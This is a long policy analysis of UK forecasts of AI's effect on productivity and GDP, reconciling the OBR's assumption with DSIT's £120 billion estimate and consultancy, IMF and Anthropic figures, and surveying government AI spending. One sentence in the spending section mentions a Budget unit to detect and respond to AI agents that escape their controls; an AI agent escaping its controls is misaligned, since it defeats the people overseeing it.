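Ministers do not choose the OBR's assumptions. In July 2025 an MP asked the Treasury to request an OBR scenario in which AI speeds up productivity growth. Reynolds, a Treasury minister, replied that the OBR makes all the judgements behind its forecasts, including those about AI (*Economic Situation*, 2025). UK Parliament records show that Reynolds pointed to the OBR again in September, when asked whether the Chancellor's economic modelling assumed productivity gains from AI.

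Officials elsewhere in government have used the OECD's range. For example, the *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* cites a potential gain of 0.4 to 1.2 percentage points a year over the next decade, almost the same as the range in Narayan's answer.

### Where the 0.2 points come from

The detailed analysis is in an annex to the OBR's *Forecasting productivity* (2025), a briefing paper that accompanied the November 2025 forecast. In the forecast, the OBR expected AI's effect to build up as more firms adopt the technology, and to reach 0.2 points in about five years. It thought AI would probably raise productivity less over that period than computers and the internet did before 2008. It stressed that the size and timing of the effect were very uncertain, and that the effect could be larger after 2030.

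The annex covers how much larger the effect could be. Bloomberg Law's *AI May Help Britain’s Economy, But Not Soon Enough for Labour* (2025) reports that the OBR thought AI could add as much as 0.8 percentage points to productivity growth within ten years, with most of the effect in the second half of the decade. That would be too late to help the government before the next election.

Even 0.2 points is a large part of the improvement the OBR expects. In November 2025 it forecast that trend productivity growth, which excludes the effects of the business cycle, would rise from 0.7% in 2025 to 1.0% in 2030. If AI's contribution grew from almost nothing to 0.2 points in that time, it would account for about two thirds of the rise. The OBR also expected growth to rise because of planning reforms and as the effects of the pandemic and the 2022 energy crisis faded.

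In October 2026 the OBR forecast slightly faster productivity growth, of 1.1% in 2031, mainly because businesses had invested more than it had expected. It did not change its medium-term forecast for total factor productivity, and it referred readers to the 2025 briefing paper for the reasoning. The 0.2 points are therefore based largely on analysis that was almost a year old, although the share of firms using AI and the ability of the best models had risen considerably since then.

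### The same scale as the £120 billion

The OBR did not publish its AI assumption in pounds. To compare it with DSIT's estimate, one has to add up the extra growth for each year to 2030 and apply the total to DSIT's baseline of £2,840 billion. If AI's contribution rises in equal steps from 2025 to reach 0.2 points in 2030, the six years add up to 0.7% of output:

*0.03 + 0.07 + 0.10 + 0.13 + 0.17 + 0.20 = 0.7%*

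*0.7% × £2,840 billion = about £20 billion*

The table compares this with other possible paths and with DSIT's scenarios.

| AI's contribution to growth | Extra output in 2030, as a share of the baseline | In pounds |
|---|---|---|
| Rises evenly to 0.2 points in 2031 | 0.6% | £17 billion |
| Rises evenly to 0.2 points in 2030 | 0.7% | £20 billion |
| 0.2 points every year from 2025 | 1.2% | £34 billion |
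| Rises evenly to 0.8 points in 2034 | 1.7% | £48 billion |
| DSIT, slow scenario | 1.9% | £55 billion |
| DSIT, medium scenario | 4.1% | £117 billion |

The fourth row is a rough version of the OBR's most optimistic figure. Even in that case, the gain in 2030 is below the range Narayan gave Parliament. By 2034 it would be 4.4%, slightly more than in DSIT's slow scenario but less than half the 10.1% in its medium one.

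The gap is a little smaller if one compares growth rates instead of levels, because DSIT's £117 billion includes about £30 billion for firms that had already adopted AI in 2024. The remaining £87 billion is still more than four times the OBR-based figure.

Recent evidence from the Bank of England is closer to the OBR's assumption. The Bank's Monetary Policy Report of 5 November, summarised in *Half a per cent in three years* (Heaton, 2026), cites firms' own estimates that AI has raised their productivity by about 0.5% over three years. The Bank calculates that this amounts to 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year since early 2024. If AI kept adding that much until 2030, output would be 0.6% to 1.2% (£17–34 billion) higher.

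On this evidence, AI is already adding about as much to growth as the OBR expects it to in the medium term. DSIT's medium scenario requires a contribution of about 0.8 percentage points in 2030, at least four times the Bank's estimate. That may be achievable, because the effect could already be growing. Survey results published earlier in the year by Yotzov and colleagues showed an average gain of less than 0.3% over three years. But both results rest on executives' rough estimates, so such a small difference may not mean much.

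### Whether DSIT's baseline already included AI

The OBR's forecast of 1.0% productivity growth in 2030 already includes the 0.2 points from AI, so without AI the figure would presumably have been about 0.8%. About £20 billion of DSIT's £117 billion is therefore already in the OBR's current forecast, which leaves just under £100 billion on top of that forecast.

The March 2025 forecast, which DSIT used as its baseline, probably included some gain from AI, but the amount is harder to identify. The OBR assumed that growth in total factor productivity would return to halfway between its averages before and after the 2008 financial crisis, with no separate term for AI. Computers and the internet were spreading quickly before the crisis, so even a partial return to that period's growth would need some new source of productivity, and AI is an obvious candidate.

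The later forecast explicitly includes a gain from AI but has lower growth overall. In November 2025 the OBR cut its medium-term forecast for productivity growth from 1.3% to 1.0% because it expected other changes to hold productivity back. For example, international trade is likely to shrink relative to the economy, and as the population ages, more people will work in health and social care, where measured productivity is relatively low. Overall growth could therefore be disappointing even if AI contributes more.

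### Why the two official numbers differ

DSIT calculated how much AI could add to the economy under each of three adoption paths, while the OBR had to decide how much of a gain from AI to include in a forecast that the government would use to set taxes and borrowing. No department has to change its budget if DSIT's figure turns out too high, but a future Chancellor may have to raise taxes, cut spending or borrow more than planned if the OBR is too optimistic.

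The OBR has also repeatedly predicted a recovery in productivity that did not happen, as its *Alternative scenarios for trend productivity* acknowledges. Over ten years it lowered its assumption for trend productivity growth from about 2.2% to about 1¼%, and it cut the assumption again in November 2025. Given this record, it makes sense to look for evidence in the data before assuming that a new technology will restore growth.

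This argument has a limit, because a median forecast isn't supposed to be cautious. If the members of the OBR's committee expected AI to add 0.5 points but wrote down 0.2 to be safe, they would understate the government's chances of meeting its fiscal rules. Past mistakes are a good reason to put more weight on the UK's record of slow growth, but not to add a safety margin on top.

DSIT and the OBR both expect most of the gain from AI to come late in the period, so timing explains little of the gap between their estimates. Even in 2030 alone, AI adds about four times as much to growth in DSIT's medium scenario as in the OBR's forecast.

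The remaining difference comes from how much each institution expects AI to change the economy. In DSIT's formula, output would rise by 0.7%, the OBR's figure, if the share of firms using AI in their core functions rose from 5% to about 8%. In DSIT's medium scenario, adoption reaches that level this year. With DSIT's adoption rate of 19.2% in 2030, output would rise by 0.7% if each firm that adopts AI gained only about a fifth as much as DSIT assumed.

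Both assumptions are open to challenge. DSIT's relies on experiments with individual tasks and leaves out the cost of reorganising work. The OBR gave more weight to national productivity statistics and to comparisons with other countries and earlier technologies, all of which provide little evidence about a technology that has changed as quickly as AI. The sector data it examined in October were too volatile to show which assumption was more accurate.

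### How productivity affects borrowing

The government's main fiscal rule, the fiscal mandate, requires a surplus on the current budget in 2029–30, meaning that revenue must cover day-to-day spending and the government borrows only to invest. In October 2026 the OBR forecast that the government would meet the rule with £15 billion to spare, down from £22 billion a year earlier, and put the chance of meeting it at 56%.

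This is a small margin by past standards. Chancellors have kept an average margin of close to £30 billion since 2010, and over the same period the median gap between the OBR's three-year-ahead borrowing forecasts and actual borrowing has been £34 billion. A modest change in productivity growth could therefore eliminate the margin or multiply it.

In November 2025 the OBR analysed two alternatives to its central forecast. In one, productivity growth stays at the average rate since the financial crisis. In the other, it rises to 1.5%, partly because AI has a larger effect and partly because more of the recent weakness proves temporary.

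| | Lower productivity | Central forecast | Higher productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth by 2030–31 | 0.5% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| GDP in 2030–31, compared with the central forecast | 2.0% lower | – | 2.6% higher |
| Government revenue in 2030–31, compared with the central forecast | £34 billion lower | – | £44 billion higher |
| Spending in 2030–31, compared with the central forecast | £3.9 billion higher | – | £5.0 billion lower |
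| Current budget in 2029–30 | £6 billion deficit | £22 billion surplus | £59 billion surplus |

Borrowing in 2030–31 is about £40 billion higher in the first case and £50 billion lower in the second, after changes in both revenue and spending. The amounts differ because productivity growth averages 0.3 percentage points below the central forecast in the first case and 0.4 points above it in the second. Spending changes mainly because the government pays more interest when it borrows more.

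The Budget does not depend on the £120 billion estimate, but its £15 billion margin depends partly on the OBR's own assumption about AI. If AI's contribution to growth rose evenly to 0.2 percentage points in 2030, it would add about 0.4% to output between 2027 and 2029. By the OBR's rule of thumb, growth that is 0.1 points lower in every year of the forecast worsens the current budget by £8 billion in 2029–30, when output would be about 0.5% lower. On that basis, if AI added nothing from 2027 onwards and no other source of growth replaced it, the margin would shrink by £6–7 billion, or more than two fifths.

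### How much tax £120 billion might bring

On the OBR's forecast from November 2025, taxes will amount to about 38% of GDP in 2030–31. If the government collected the same share of DSIT's central estimate, it would receive about £46 billion a year:

*38% × £120 billion = £46 billion*

This is about three times the current margin on the fiscal mandate, but it is only a rough guide because the amount of tax depends on who receives the extra income. The OBR puts the effective tax rate (the share the government collects) at around 40% for labour income and 17% for company profits. The amounts below are illustrations, not official estimates.

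| Assumption | Extra revenue from £120 billion |
|---|---|
| Taxes take their average share of GDP (38%) | £46 billion |
| The government receives the same share as in the OBR's higher-productivity scenario (47%) | £56 billion |
| All the extra output becomes wages (40%) | £48 billion |
| Half becomes wages and half profits | £34 billion |
| All of it becomes profits (17%) | £20 billion |
| Average share, without the £20 billion of output the OBR already expects | £38 billion |

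The highest figure comes from the OBR's scenario in which GDP is 2.6% higher, or about £94 billion, of which £44 billion goes to the government. The government's share is above average because income tax thresholds do not rise with earnings in the scenario, so workers pay a higher rate on more of their income. The rows for wages and profits leave out VAT and other taxes on spending from that income, which the OBR puts at about 10% of consumption. If workers spent everything they had left after tax, these taxes would add about £7 billion to the £48 billion.

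There are several reasons to expect less than £46 billion. If firms use AI mainly to employ fewer people, more of the gain will go to profits, which are taxed more lightly than wages. The OBR already expects wages to grow more slowly than productivity in the medium term, as firms rebuild their profit margins. Higher investment would also reduce tax receipts at first, because companies can deduct much of it from their taxable profits.

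The OBR's November 2025 forecast shows how much the type of income matters for revenue. Its cut to forecast productivity growth could by itself have reduced revenue in 2029–30 by about £16 billion. Instead, expected revenue before new policies rose by £16 billion, because the OBR also predicted higher inflation and a larger share of the economy's income going to wages. An AI boom that raised profits while wages stagnated could bring strong growth but disappointing revenue.

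Job losses would reduce the gain further, because unemployed people pay less tax and may claim benefits. The OBR estimated in March 2026 that borrowing would be about £20 billion a year higher if unemployment peaked at around 7%. That estimate gives a sense of the possible cost, although it was not about AI.

Some of the revenue would also go to public services. In the OBR's productivity scenarios, departments' budgets stay the same in pounds even as the economy grows. But if AI raised private-sector pay, the government would probably have to pay teachers and nurses more to keep them. The OBR's October forecast puts departmental spending at about 20% of GDP in 2031–32. Keeping that share constant in an economy that was £120 billion larger would cost £24 billion, about half the extra tax.

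Higher interest rates could also offset part of the gain to the public finances. The OBR notes that some commentators attribute part of the recent global rise in government borrowing costs to AI investment competing for finance. A one-percentage-point rise in interest rates would add about £16 billion a year to government borrowing in the medium term.

### What the Budget relies on

The £120 billion is an estimate for 2030, but the fiscal mandate applies to 2029–30, most of which falls in 2029. DSIT's formula gives a gain of about £92 billion for 2029. Taxed at 38%, that would bring in £35 billion, of which the OBR's AI assumption already accounts for about £5 billion. A Chancellor who planned on DSIT's medium scenario could therefore spend about £30 billion more in 2029–30 and, on paper, still meet the mandate with £15 billion to spare.

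The tax and spending plans in the October 2026 Budget rest on the OBR's forecast, in which AI adds 0.2 percentage points to productivity growth by the medium term. Cutting the government's headline figure from £400 billion to £120 billion created no shortfall in the public finances, because neither figure was part of that forecast. If AI raises output as quickly as DSIT's medium scenario suggests, the extra revenue will appear first in tax receipts and later in the OBR's forecasts, and will count towards the fiscal rules only once it is in those forecasts.

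## How other forecasts compare

In June 2026 the consultancy BCG estimated that AI could add between £400 billion and £1 trillion to the UK economy. The lower figure matches the one Public First produced for Google in 2023, but it represents a far smaller effect. BCG's £400 billion is the total gain over ten years, while Public First's is most likely the extra output in 2030 alone. In BCG's lower scenario, the gain in 2030 is about £24 billion.

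### How £400 billion becomes £78 billion

BCG published enough of its method to convert the total into yearly amounts. It added up the gains for each year from 2027 to 2036, and assumed that each year's gain depends on how far adoption has risen from its starting point of 8% of firms towards 76%:

*gain in a given year = full gain × (adoption that year − 8%) ÷ (76% − 8%)*

Putting BCG's adoption curve into this formula gives the amounts below.

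| Year | Firms using AI | Share of the full gain | Gain if the total is £400 billion | Gain if the total is £1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 11% | 5% | £4 billion | £10 billion |
| 2028 | 16% | 12% | £9 billion | £23 billion |
| 2029 | 22% | 21% | £16 billion | £40 billion |
| 2030 | 29% | 31% | £24 billion | £61 billion |
| 2031 | 38% | 44% | £34 billion | £85 billion |
| 2032 | 47% | 57% | £44 billion | £111 billion |
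| 2033 | 56% | 70% | £54 billion | £136 billion |
| 2034 | 64% | 82% | £64 billion | £159 billion |
| 2035 | 71% | 92% | £72 billion | £179 billion |
| 2036 | 76% | 100% | £78 billion | £195 billion |

The ten shares add up to 5.12, so the full gain is £400 billion divided by 5.12, or £78 billion. BCG's growth rate gives almost the same answer. An extra 0.3 percentage points a year for ten years is about 3%, and 3% of the UK's output in 2024 is £77 billion.

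Even the highest scenario in Ruparel and colleagues' article for BCG puts AI's impact in 2030 at only about half of DSIT's central figure. BCG's estimate looks much larger because the article's title gives £1 trillion, a total for the ten years to 2034, whereas DSIT's £120 billion is for 2030 alone. Over the same ten years, DSIT's medium scenario adds up to about £1.3 trillion.

Some forecasts can't be converted with any confidence. Turner, in *AI Could Add £736bn to UK GDP by 2038*, reports an estimate by the consultancy Accenture without saying whether the £736 billion is one year's extra output or a total over several years. If it is the gain in 2038, it is about 23% of output that year, assuming DSIT's baseline keeps growing at the same average rate. If it is the sum of annual gains that rise in equal steps from 2027, the gain in 2038 is about 3.5% of output.

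### Public First's estimates for Microsoft and Google

Public First used a method for Microsoft that was similar to the one it had used for Google. It asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model, to judge whether AI could significantly speed up each of more than 17,000 combinations of task and occupation, and then weighted the occupations by their share of the UK's wage bill. This time it also published its assumption that adoption follows an S-shaped curve over 20 years, starting in 2022.

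Public First's report for Microsoft puts the gain at £550 billion by 2035 and describes it as an increase in the size of GDP, which makes it a level gain. That is about 18% of DSIT's baseline extended to 2035. Public First equated the £550 billion with 2% of extra growth a year, which would give a slightly larger gain of 22% over ten years. Microsoft's *AI could boost UK GDP by £550 billion by 2035, research shows* calls the same figure an opportunity "over the next 10 years", which readers could easily take to mean a ten-year total.

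The report is also unclear about what produces the gain. In one place Public First attributes the £550 billion to AI and cloud computing combined, and in another to AI alone. The published method covers only generative AI.

Public First calculated that the gain in 2035 would be over £150 billion smaller if AI took five years longer to spread. That difference indicates how steep the adoption curve is, which allows a rough estimate for 2030. On a symmetrical curve that fits the £150 billion loss, AI would add about 8% to output in 2030, or £230 billion. This suggests that Public First's later model implied little more than half the £400 billion estimate it had given Google for the same year.

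The £400 billion figure nevertheless appeared again in April 2025, when Public First and Google published a study of AI training. In *Unlocking the £200 Billion AI Opportunity*, Stanton (2025) wrote for Public First that the UK could gain "up to £400 billion in annual economic growth", and that half of it depended on getting workers to use AI. The word "annual" supports reading the figure as an increase in the level of yearly output. Taken literally, though, the full phrase would mean the economy growing by an extra £400 billion every year, far more than Public First's growth rate of 2.6% would produce.

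In the 2025 study, teachers, trade union members and employees of small businesses received a few hours of AI training and reported saving the equivalent of 122 hours a year. If every worker in the country saved that much and used all of it to produce more, output in 2030 would be about £217 billion higher, close to the £200 billion in the title. That would be a very large change from what Stanton describes, where 34% of workers used generative AI and fewer than half of those used it daily. The training raised daily use sharply, but the time savings are self-reported and don't measure output.

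### Older forecasts for 2030

Large forecasts for the UK predate ChatGPT. In 2017 the accountancy and consulting firm PwC predicted that AI could raise UK GDP by 10% by 2030. BetaNews' *AI could boost UK's GDP by 10 percent by 2030* gives this as £232 billion. On DSIT's baseline, 10% would be £284 billion, so percentages are safer for comparing forecasts made in different years.

PwC expected most of the gain to come from consumers, who would buy more because AI made products cheaper, more varied and better suited to them. Higher productivity made up a smaller part of PwC's forecast but all of DSIT's. PwC also expected people to take some of the time AI saved as leisure, which would make them better off without adding much to GDP.

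Critics of the forecast at the time included Mathew Lawrence of the think tank IPPR, who told Verdict he doubted AI would completely transform the economy by 2030. He pointed out that everyday life had not changed that radically since the early 2000s.

McKinsey, another consultancy, predicted a bigger boost to GDP than PwC did, at 22% by 2030, according to City AM's *AI to boost British GDP by a fifth in the next decade*. That would be about £625 billion on DSIT's baseline, more than five times DSIT's central estimate.

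Either forecast could still prove right, because 2030 is more than three years away. But firms told the Bank of England that AI had raised their productivity by only about 0.5% over three years. If that is roughly true of the whole economy, nearly all of the 10% gain PwC forecast would have to come between now and 2030.

### Scenarios from Anthropic's research

The British Chambers of Commerce, a network of local business organisations, published modelling in November 2026 that puts the gain from AI at between about 2% and over 10% of GDP by the end of 2031. The range reflects different adoption scenarios, which the AI company Anthropic researched. It is equivalent to about £60 billion to more than £290 billion on DSIT's baseline, extended by a year.

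Anthropic had published scenarios for the United States two months earlier. *How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026) gives Anthropic's projections of American GDP in January 2030. GDP is $33.56 trillion without AI, $34.10 trillion in the modest scenario (1.6% higher than without AI), $36.34 trillion in the substantial one (8.3% higher) and $44.44 trillion in the extreme one (32% higher).

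The scenarios differ in both what AI can do and how much firms use it. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) describes the substantial scenario, in which AI can do half of all knowledge work by 2030, mostly by itself, although firms do not yet use it for all of that work. The economy grows at twice its normal rate, and knowledge workers' wages stall. In the extreme scenario, AI outperforms people at nearly every knowledge-work task and the economy grows by 15% a year, but unemployment rises well above its level in a typical recession.

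These scenarios allow for far more capable AI than DSIT's, the most optimistic of which adds only 5% to output in 2030. Anthropic did not present its scenarios as predictions, and it released a tool that lets people enter their own assumptions. The scenarios therefore show how much depends on progress in AI, not how likely each outcome is.

### The IMF's model of the UK

The recent official estimate closest to DSIT's comes from a July 2026 IMF paper on the UK by Bellon and colleagues, who modelled how firms would adopt AI as it became cheaper. In their baseline, output is 3.26% higher after five years and 7.96% higher after ten. If the five years began in 2025, the gain in 2030 would be about £93 billion, compared with DSIT's £117 billion.

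The forecasts are similar, but the gains come about in very different ways. Total factor productivity rises by only 1.4% over ten years in the IMF model, compared with about 6.3% in the OECD scenario behind DSIT's central estimate. Most of the IMF's gain comes from investment, because cheaper AI leads firms to spend heavily on computing, infrastructure and reorganisation.

| | Total factor productivity gain over ten years | Output or labour productivity gain over ten years | Ratio |
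|---|---|---|---|
| OECD medium scenario, as used by DSIT | about 6.3% | 10.1% | 1.6 |
| IMF baseline | 1.4% | 8.0% | 5.7 |

The IMF's result depends most on two assumptions. The first is how much of the economy's work AI eventually takes over. Bellon and colleagues assumed that AI would raise the share of income going to owners of capital by about 10 percentage points over 17 years, half the time the automation of routine work took to do the same between 1980 and 2014. The second is that AI cuts the cost of each automated task by 27%, the same figure Acemoglu used in his much lower estimate for the United States.

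A gain that depends on investment is worth less to the country than the same gain from greater efficiency, because firms have to pay for the equipment and replace it when it wears out or becomes obsolete. GDP does not subtract those costs. Bellon and colleagues also warn that the output gain may overstate the increase in what the UK itself produces, because some of the investment would go on services from foreign companies. They describe their scenarios as illustrations of what policy could achieve, not as a forecast.

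### Other recent estimates for the UK

In early December 2026, the accountancy and consulting firm EY estimated that the economy could be nearly £50 billion larger by 2030 if growth from AI investment continued (Ingham, 2026, *EY lifts UK growth forecast to 1.6 per cent on AI investment*). That is about 1.7% of DSIT's baseline, slightly less than the gain in DSIT's slow scenario.

EY's £50 billion figure covers only part of what AI might contribute. EY expects the economy to grow by 1.2% in 2027 and 1.4% in 2028. If the AI boom continues, it apparently expects 1.7% and 1.9% instead. The £50 billion seems to be the cumulative difference between these two growth paths. EY also raised its growth forecast for 2026 from 0.9% to 1.6%, partly because of AI investment, so its main forecast already includes some of AI's effect.

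The Learning and Work Institute, a research organisation, estimated with the Rigby Foundation that AI and better training could raise productivity by about 2.3% by 2035. Business Quarter's *AI skills gap threatens £80bn productivity prize* (2026) puts this gain at up to £80 billion. The institute's central scenario assumes comprehensive training across the workforce, yet its gain in 2035 is little more than half the gain in DSIT's medium scenario for 2030. The institute had reason to be cautious about current use, because 85% of respondents to its survey said their organisations used AI but only 18% called that use extensive.

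The Productivity Institute, a research body with partners across the UK, estimated that firms could add 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points a year to productivity growth by closing the gap between what AI could do for them and what it does now. The research was for Bytes Technology Group, a British technology company, according to the institute's *Businesses are investing in AI faster than they can make it pay*. If the extra growth lasted ten years, productivity would be about 5% to 7% higher. DSIT's medium scenario uses 0.97 points a year.

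The Confederation of British Industry (CBI), a business lobby group, and the consultancy Oliver Wyman reviewed other people's research in *The adoption decade* (2026). The review puts a typical central estimate of AI's impact at about 2% to 5% of GDP over five to ten years, resulting from 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year. The low ends of these ranges do not match, because 0.1 points a year would raise output by only 1% over ten years. The review also assumes that nothing goes badly wrong, on the grounds that good policy can reduce the risks.

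The Bank of England has focused more on what AI is already doing. Bailey (2026), the Bank's governor, said in May that AI was likely to be the next general-purpose technology, like electricity or computing. But he also said how quickly it would affect productivity was "an open question", Bruce (2026) reported for Reuters in *BoE's Bailey says AI productivity boost may take time to emerge*. If the gains that firms report to the Bank continued, output would be 0.6% to 1.2% higher in 2030.

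Data on individual industries do not yet support a higher figure. *Is artificial intelligence making us more productive?* (2026), an analysis on the Bank's staff blog, Bank Underground, finds that manufacturing and administrative services, two of the sectors that use AI, contributed to growth in output per hour. Finance reduced growth, although it is a large sector and a strong adopter of AI. This may be because statisticians measure the sector's output poorly, or because other problems outweighed the benefits of AI, according to the analysis.

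Estimates for other countries vary just as much. Oxford Economics' *The economic impact of AI* forecasts that American productivity will rise by about 3.5% over the next decade in its central case. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists two much higher forecasts from 2023. Goldman Sachs expected AI to add 1.5 percentage points a year to growth, and the economists Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek expected 2.8 points. Over ten years, these rates would make output about 16% and 32% higher.

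### The forecasts on one scale

The table shows how much higher output or productivity would be in a given year than without AI. "Published" means that the forecaster gave the percentage. "Calculated" means that the forecaster did not publish the percentage, so it is converted from pounds, dollars or growth rates. Most conversions from pounds use DSIT's baseline, extended after 2030 at the same average growth rate.

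| Forecast | Year | Level gain | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England, if the gains firms report continue | 2030 | 0.6–1.2% | Calculated |
| OBR | 2030 | 0.7% | Calculated |
| BCG, off-the-shelf tools | 2030 | 1.0% | Calculated |
| EY, via Ingham | 2030 | 1.7% | Calculated |
| DSIT, slow scenario | 2030 | 1.9% | Calculated |
| BCG, highest scenario | 2030 | 2.4% | Calculated |
| IMF, Bellon and colleagues | 2030, if year one is 2026 | 3.3% | Published |
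| DSIT, medium scenario | 2030 | 4.1% | Published |
| DSIT, rapid scenario | 2030 | 5.0% | Calculated |
| PwC, via Verdict | 2030 | 10% | Published |
| Public First for Google, as a level gain | 2030 | 14% | Calculated |
| McKinsey, via City AM | 2030 | 22% | Published |
| Anthropic, United States, via Brown | January 2030 | 1.6%, 8.3% or 32% | Calculated |
| British Chambers of Commerce | End of 2031 | about 2% to over 10% | Published |
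| DSIT, medium scenario | 2034 | 10.1% | Published |
| Learning and Work Institute, via Business Quarter | 2035 | 2.3% | Published |
| Public First for Microsoft | 2035 | 18% | Calculated |
| IMF, Bellon and colleagues | 2035, if year one is 2026 | 8.0% | Published |
| BCG, off-the-shelf tools | 2036 | 3.0% | Calculated |
| BCG, highest scenario | 2036 | 7.6% | Calculated |
| Accenture, via Turner | 2038 | 3.5% or 23% | Calculated |
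| CBI and Oliver Wyman, review | After 5–10 years | about 2–5% | Published |
| The Productivity Institute | After 10 years | 5–7% | Calculated |
| Oxford Economics, United States | After 10 years | 3.5% | Published |
| Goldman Sachs, via Cunningham | After 10 years | 16% | Calculated |
| Baily and colleagues, via Cunningham | After 10 years | 32% | Calculated |

DSIT's central estimate is high compared with recent UK work but well below the older consultancy forecasts. The UK forecasts for 2030 range from under 1% to 22%. Excluding those from PwC, McKinsey and Public First, the highest is 5%.

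### Why the forecasts differ so much

Some of the spread comes from comparing different years. BCG's scenario for off-the-shelf tools gives 1.0% in 2030 and 3.0% in 2036, and the figure rises only because more firms adopt the same technology. Public First's calculation for Microsoft shows a similar effect, with a five-year delay removing more than a quarter of the gain in 2035.

A forecast with faster adoption can still have a smaller gain, however. BCG has 29% of firms using AI in 2030 and DSIT's medium scenario has 19%, but DSIT's gain is larger because each adopter benefits more. Each percentage point of adoption raises output by about 0.22% in DSIT's medium scenario, by 0.11% in BCG's highest scenario and by less than 0.05% in BCG's lowest.

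Part of that difference comes from assumptions about how much time AI saves on each task and how much of that saving remains outside experiments. The Productivity Institute gives the example of software development, where programmers with AI tools write more than three times as much code but release only 30% more software, because people still have to check, test and launch it. A forecaster who used the first figure would predict an output gain at least six times as large as one who used the second.

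Assumptions about future AI have the largest effect on these forecasts. Anthropic's extreme scenario for the United States produces 20 times the gain of its modest one within four years. BCG deliberately counted only what AI can do today, and DSIT assumed models no better than those of 2023. Both estimates will therefore look too low if firms can use much better models widely by 2030. The older forecasts from PwC and McKinsey show the risk of estimating too high, since very capable AI did arrive but has so far had little visible effect on national productivity.

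The price of AI matters too. Bellon and colleagues assumed that AI would keep getting cheaper and that competition would pass part of the savings on to users. When they made foreign AI 25% more expensive for British firms in their model, the gain in output after five years fell from 3.26% to 0.54%. Most of the forecasts in the table use formulas that leave out price, so they cannot capture this effect.

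Finally, forecasters count different things. PwC included extra consumer demand for better products, EY measured a boom in AI investment, and the IMF's result comes mostly from the equipment and services that firms buy to use AI. BCG and DSIT counted only the gain to firms that adopt AI. CBI and Oliver Wyman treat the AI industry as a separate source of growth. Drawing on European research, they put the contribution of data centres, cloud services and related investment at between 0.1% and 5% of European GDP over five to ten years, depending mainly on how much of the industry is based in Europe.

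### Whether sponsors get bigger numbers

CBI and Oliver Wyman left organisations that "may have a natural bias" out of their review because they found that such organisations' estimates tend to be more positive or more negative depending on their business model. The forecasts at the top of the UK table give this some support. Public First produced its two estimates for Google and Microsoft, which sell AI, while McKinsey and PwC advise companies on using it.

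Several organisations with a commercial interest in AI have nonetheless published modest forecasts. EY's forecast gain for 2030 is below the gain in DSIT's slow scenario. BCG sells AI projects, yet its highest growth rate is lower than the one behind DSIT's central estimate. The Productivity Institute's estimates for Bytes Technology Group are in the same range as BCG's. Anthropic stands to benefit from excitement about AI, but its modest scenario adds only 1.6% to American output.

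High estimates also come from people with no obvious product to sell. DSIT's estimate is higher than most recent commercial ones, although ministers have an interest in good news about growth. The economists Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek made the joint highest forecast in the table. Acemoglu, also an economist, made an estimate that is among the lowest anywhere.

There is too little evidence to separate the sponsor's influence from other factors. The two large figures that AI companies paid for came from the same consultancy, which used much the same method for both, so they count as little more than one case. Companies can also choose not to publish disappointing results, and outsiders would not know how often that happens.

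A sponsor's or publisher's interest is easier to see in the choice of headline than in the model. BCG chose to lead with £1 trillion rather than £78 billion in 2036 or 0.3 points of growth a year. The age of a forecast predicts its size at least as well as who paid for it. PwC, McKinsey and Public First all made their forecasts for 2030 before there was much evidence of how firms would use generative AI. The UK estimates for 2030 made since 2025 are all at or below 5%, whether they came from a government department, a consultancy or the IMF.

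## What the lower figure means for AI and growth policy

There is no evidence that the government has cut, delayed or redesigned any AI policy because it now quotes £120 billion instead of £400 billion. Since DSIT first published the lower range in October 2025, ministers have announced more training, support for businesses and money for AI companies. The new estimate gives them a reason to help firms adopt AI faster, but nobody can use it to work out what a particular programme is worth.

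### What the government is paying for

The largest sums are for computing power. In its January 2026 progress report on the Action Plan, the UK government said it had committed £2 billion to increase the country's computing capacity twentyfold by 2030. It had also chosen five AI Growth Zones, areas where data centre developers get help with planning permission and electricity.

In June 2026 the government shifted its focus to businesses that use AI. It had asked a "champion" from each of eight industries for an adoption plan, and responded to the first plans with a package of over £200 million. Half of that goes to a fund run by BridgeAI, a programme that pairs British AI companies with businesses willing to test their products. Another £20 million goes to the Early Careers Jobs Alliance, in which employers and unions will study how AI affects people's first jobs.

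John Healey, Chancellor since the summer, announced a further package on 24 October (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). In the Budget four days later, he added a £40 million unit to detect and respond to AI agents that escape their controls. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) puts the total at more than £700 million.

| Policy | Date | Money | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
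| Computing capacity | Progress report, January 2026 | £2 billion | Twentyfold increase by 2030 |
| AI Growth Zones | Progress report, January 2026 | £28.2 billion of investment, plus £5 million per zone for local adoption | More than 15,000 jobs |
| Sovereign AI Unit | Progress report, January 2026 | Up to £500 million | Invest in British AI companies |
| AI Skills Boost | Expanded January 2026 | Free courses, run with 11 companies | Train 10 million workers by 2030 |
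| Adoption package | June 2026 | Over £200 million | Help firms test and use AI |
| AI Hardware Plan | June 2026 | Over £1.1 billion | Chips, skills and a supercomputer |
| Chancellor's plan and Budget | October 2026 | More than £700 million | Security, AI companies, local adoption |

Some of these sums may overlap, so adding them up would not give a reliable total. Not all of the money is new, either. The June policy paper lists £200 million for TechFirst, a programme that teaches young people technology skills, but the government had committed £187 million to it by January.

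About two thirds of the money in the 24 October plan is for security, including £165 million to guard against biological threats, £120 million for the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, and £130 million for cyber defence. British AI firms and chip designers get £138 million, according to Stan (2026), in *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package*. The item aimed most directly at adoption is £30 million for partnerships with mayors. Ingham (2026), in *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget*, reports that these will support local businesses and teach workers AI skills.

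HM Treasury argues that the UK will gain economically from AI only if its infrastructure and businesses can withstand attacks. That is plausible, but it makes most of the October spending insurance, and the case for that spending does not depend on whether AI adds £120 billion or £400 billion.

### Whether the lower figure changed any policy

Narayan announced no change of policy in the parliamentary answer, which came too late to affect the Budget. The Treasury sent its final policy decisions to the OBR on 20 October and published its AI plan on 24 October. Narayan replied to Spencer on 26 October.

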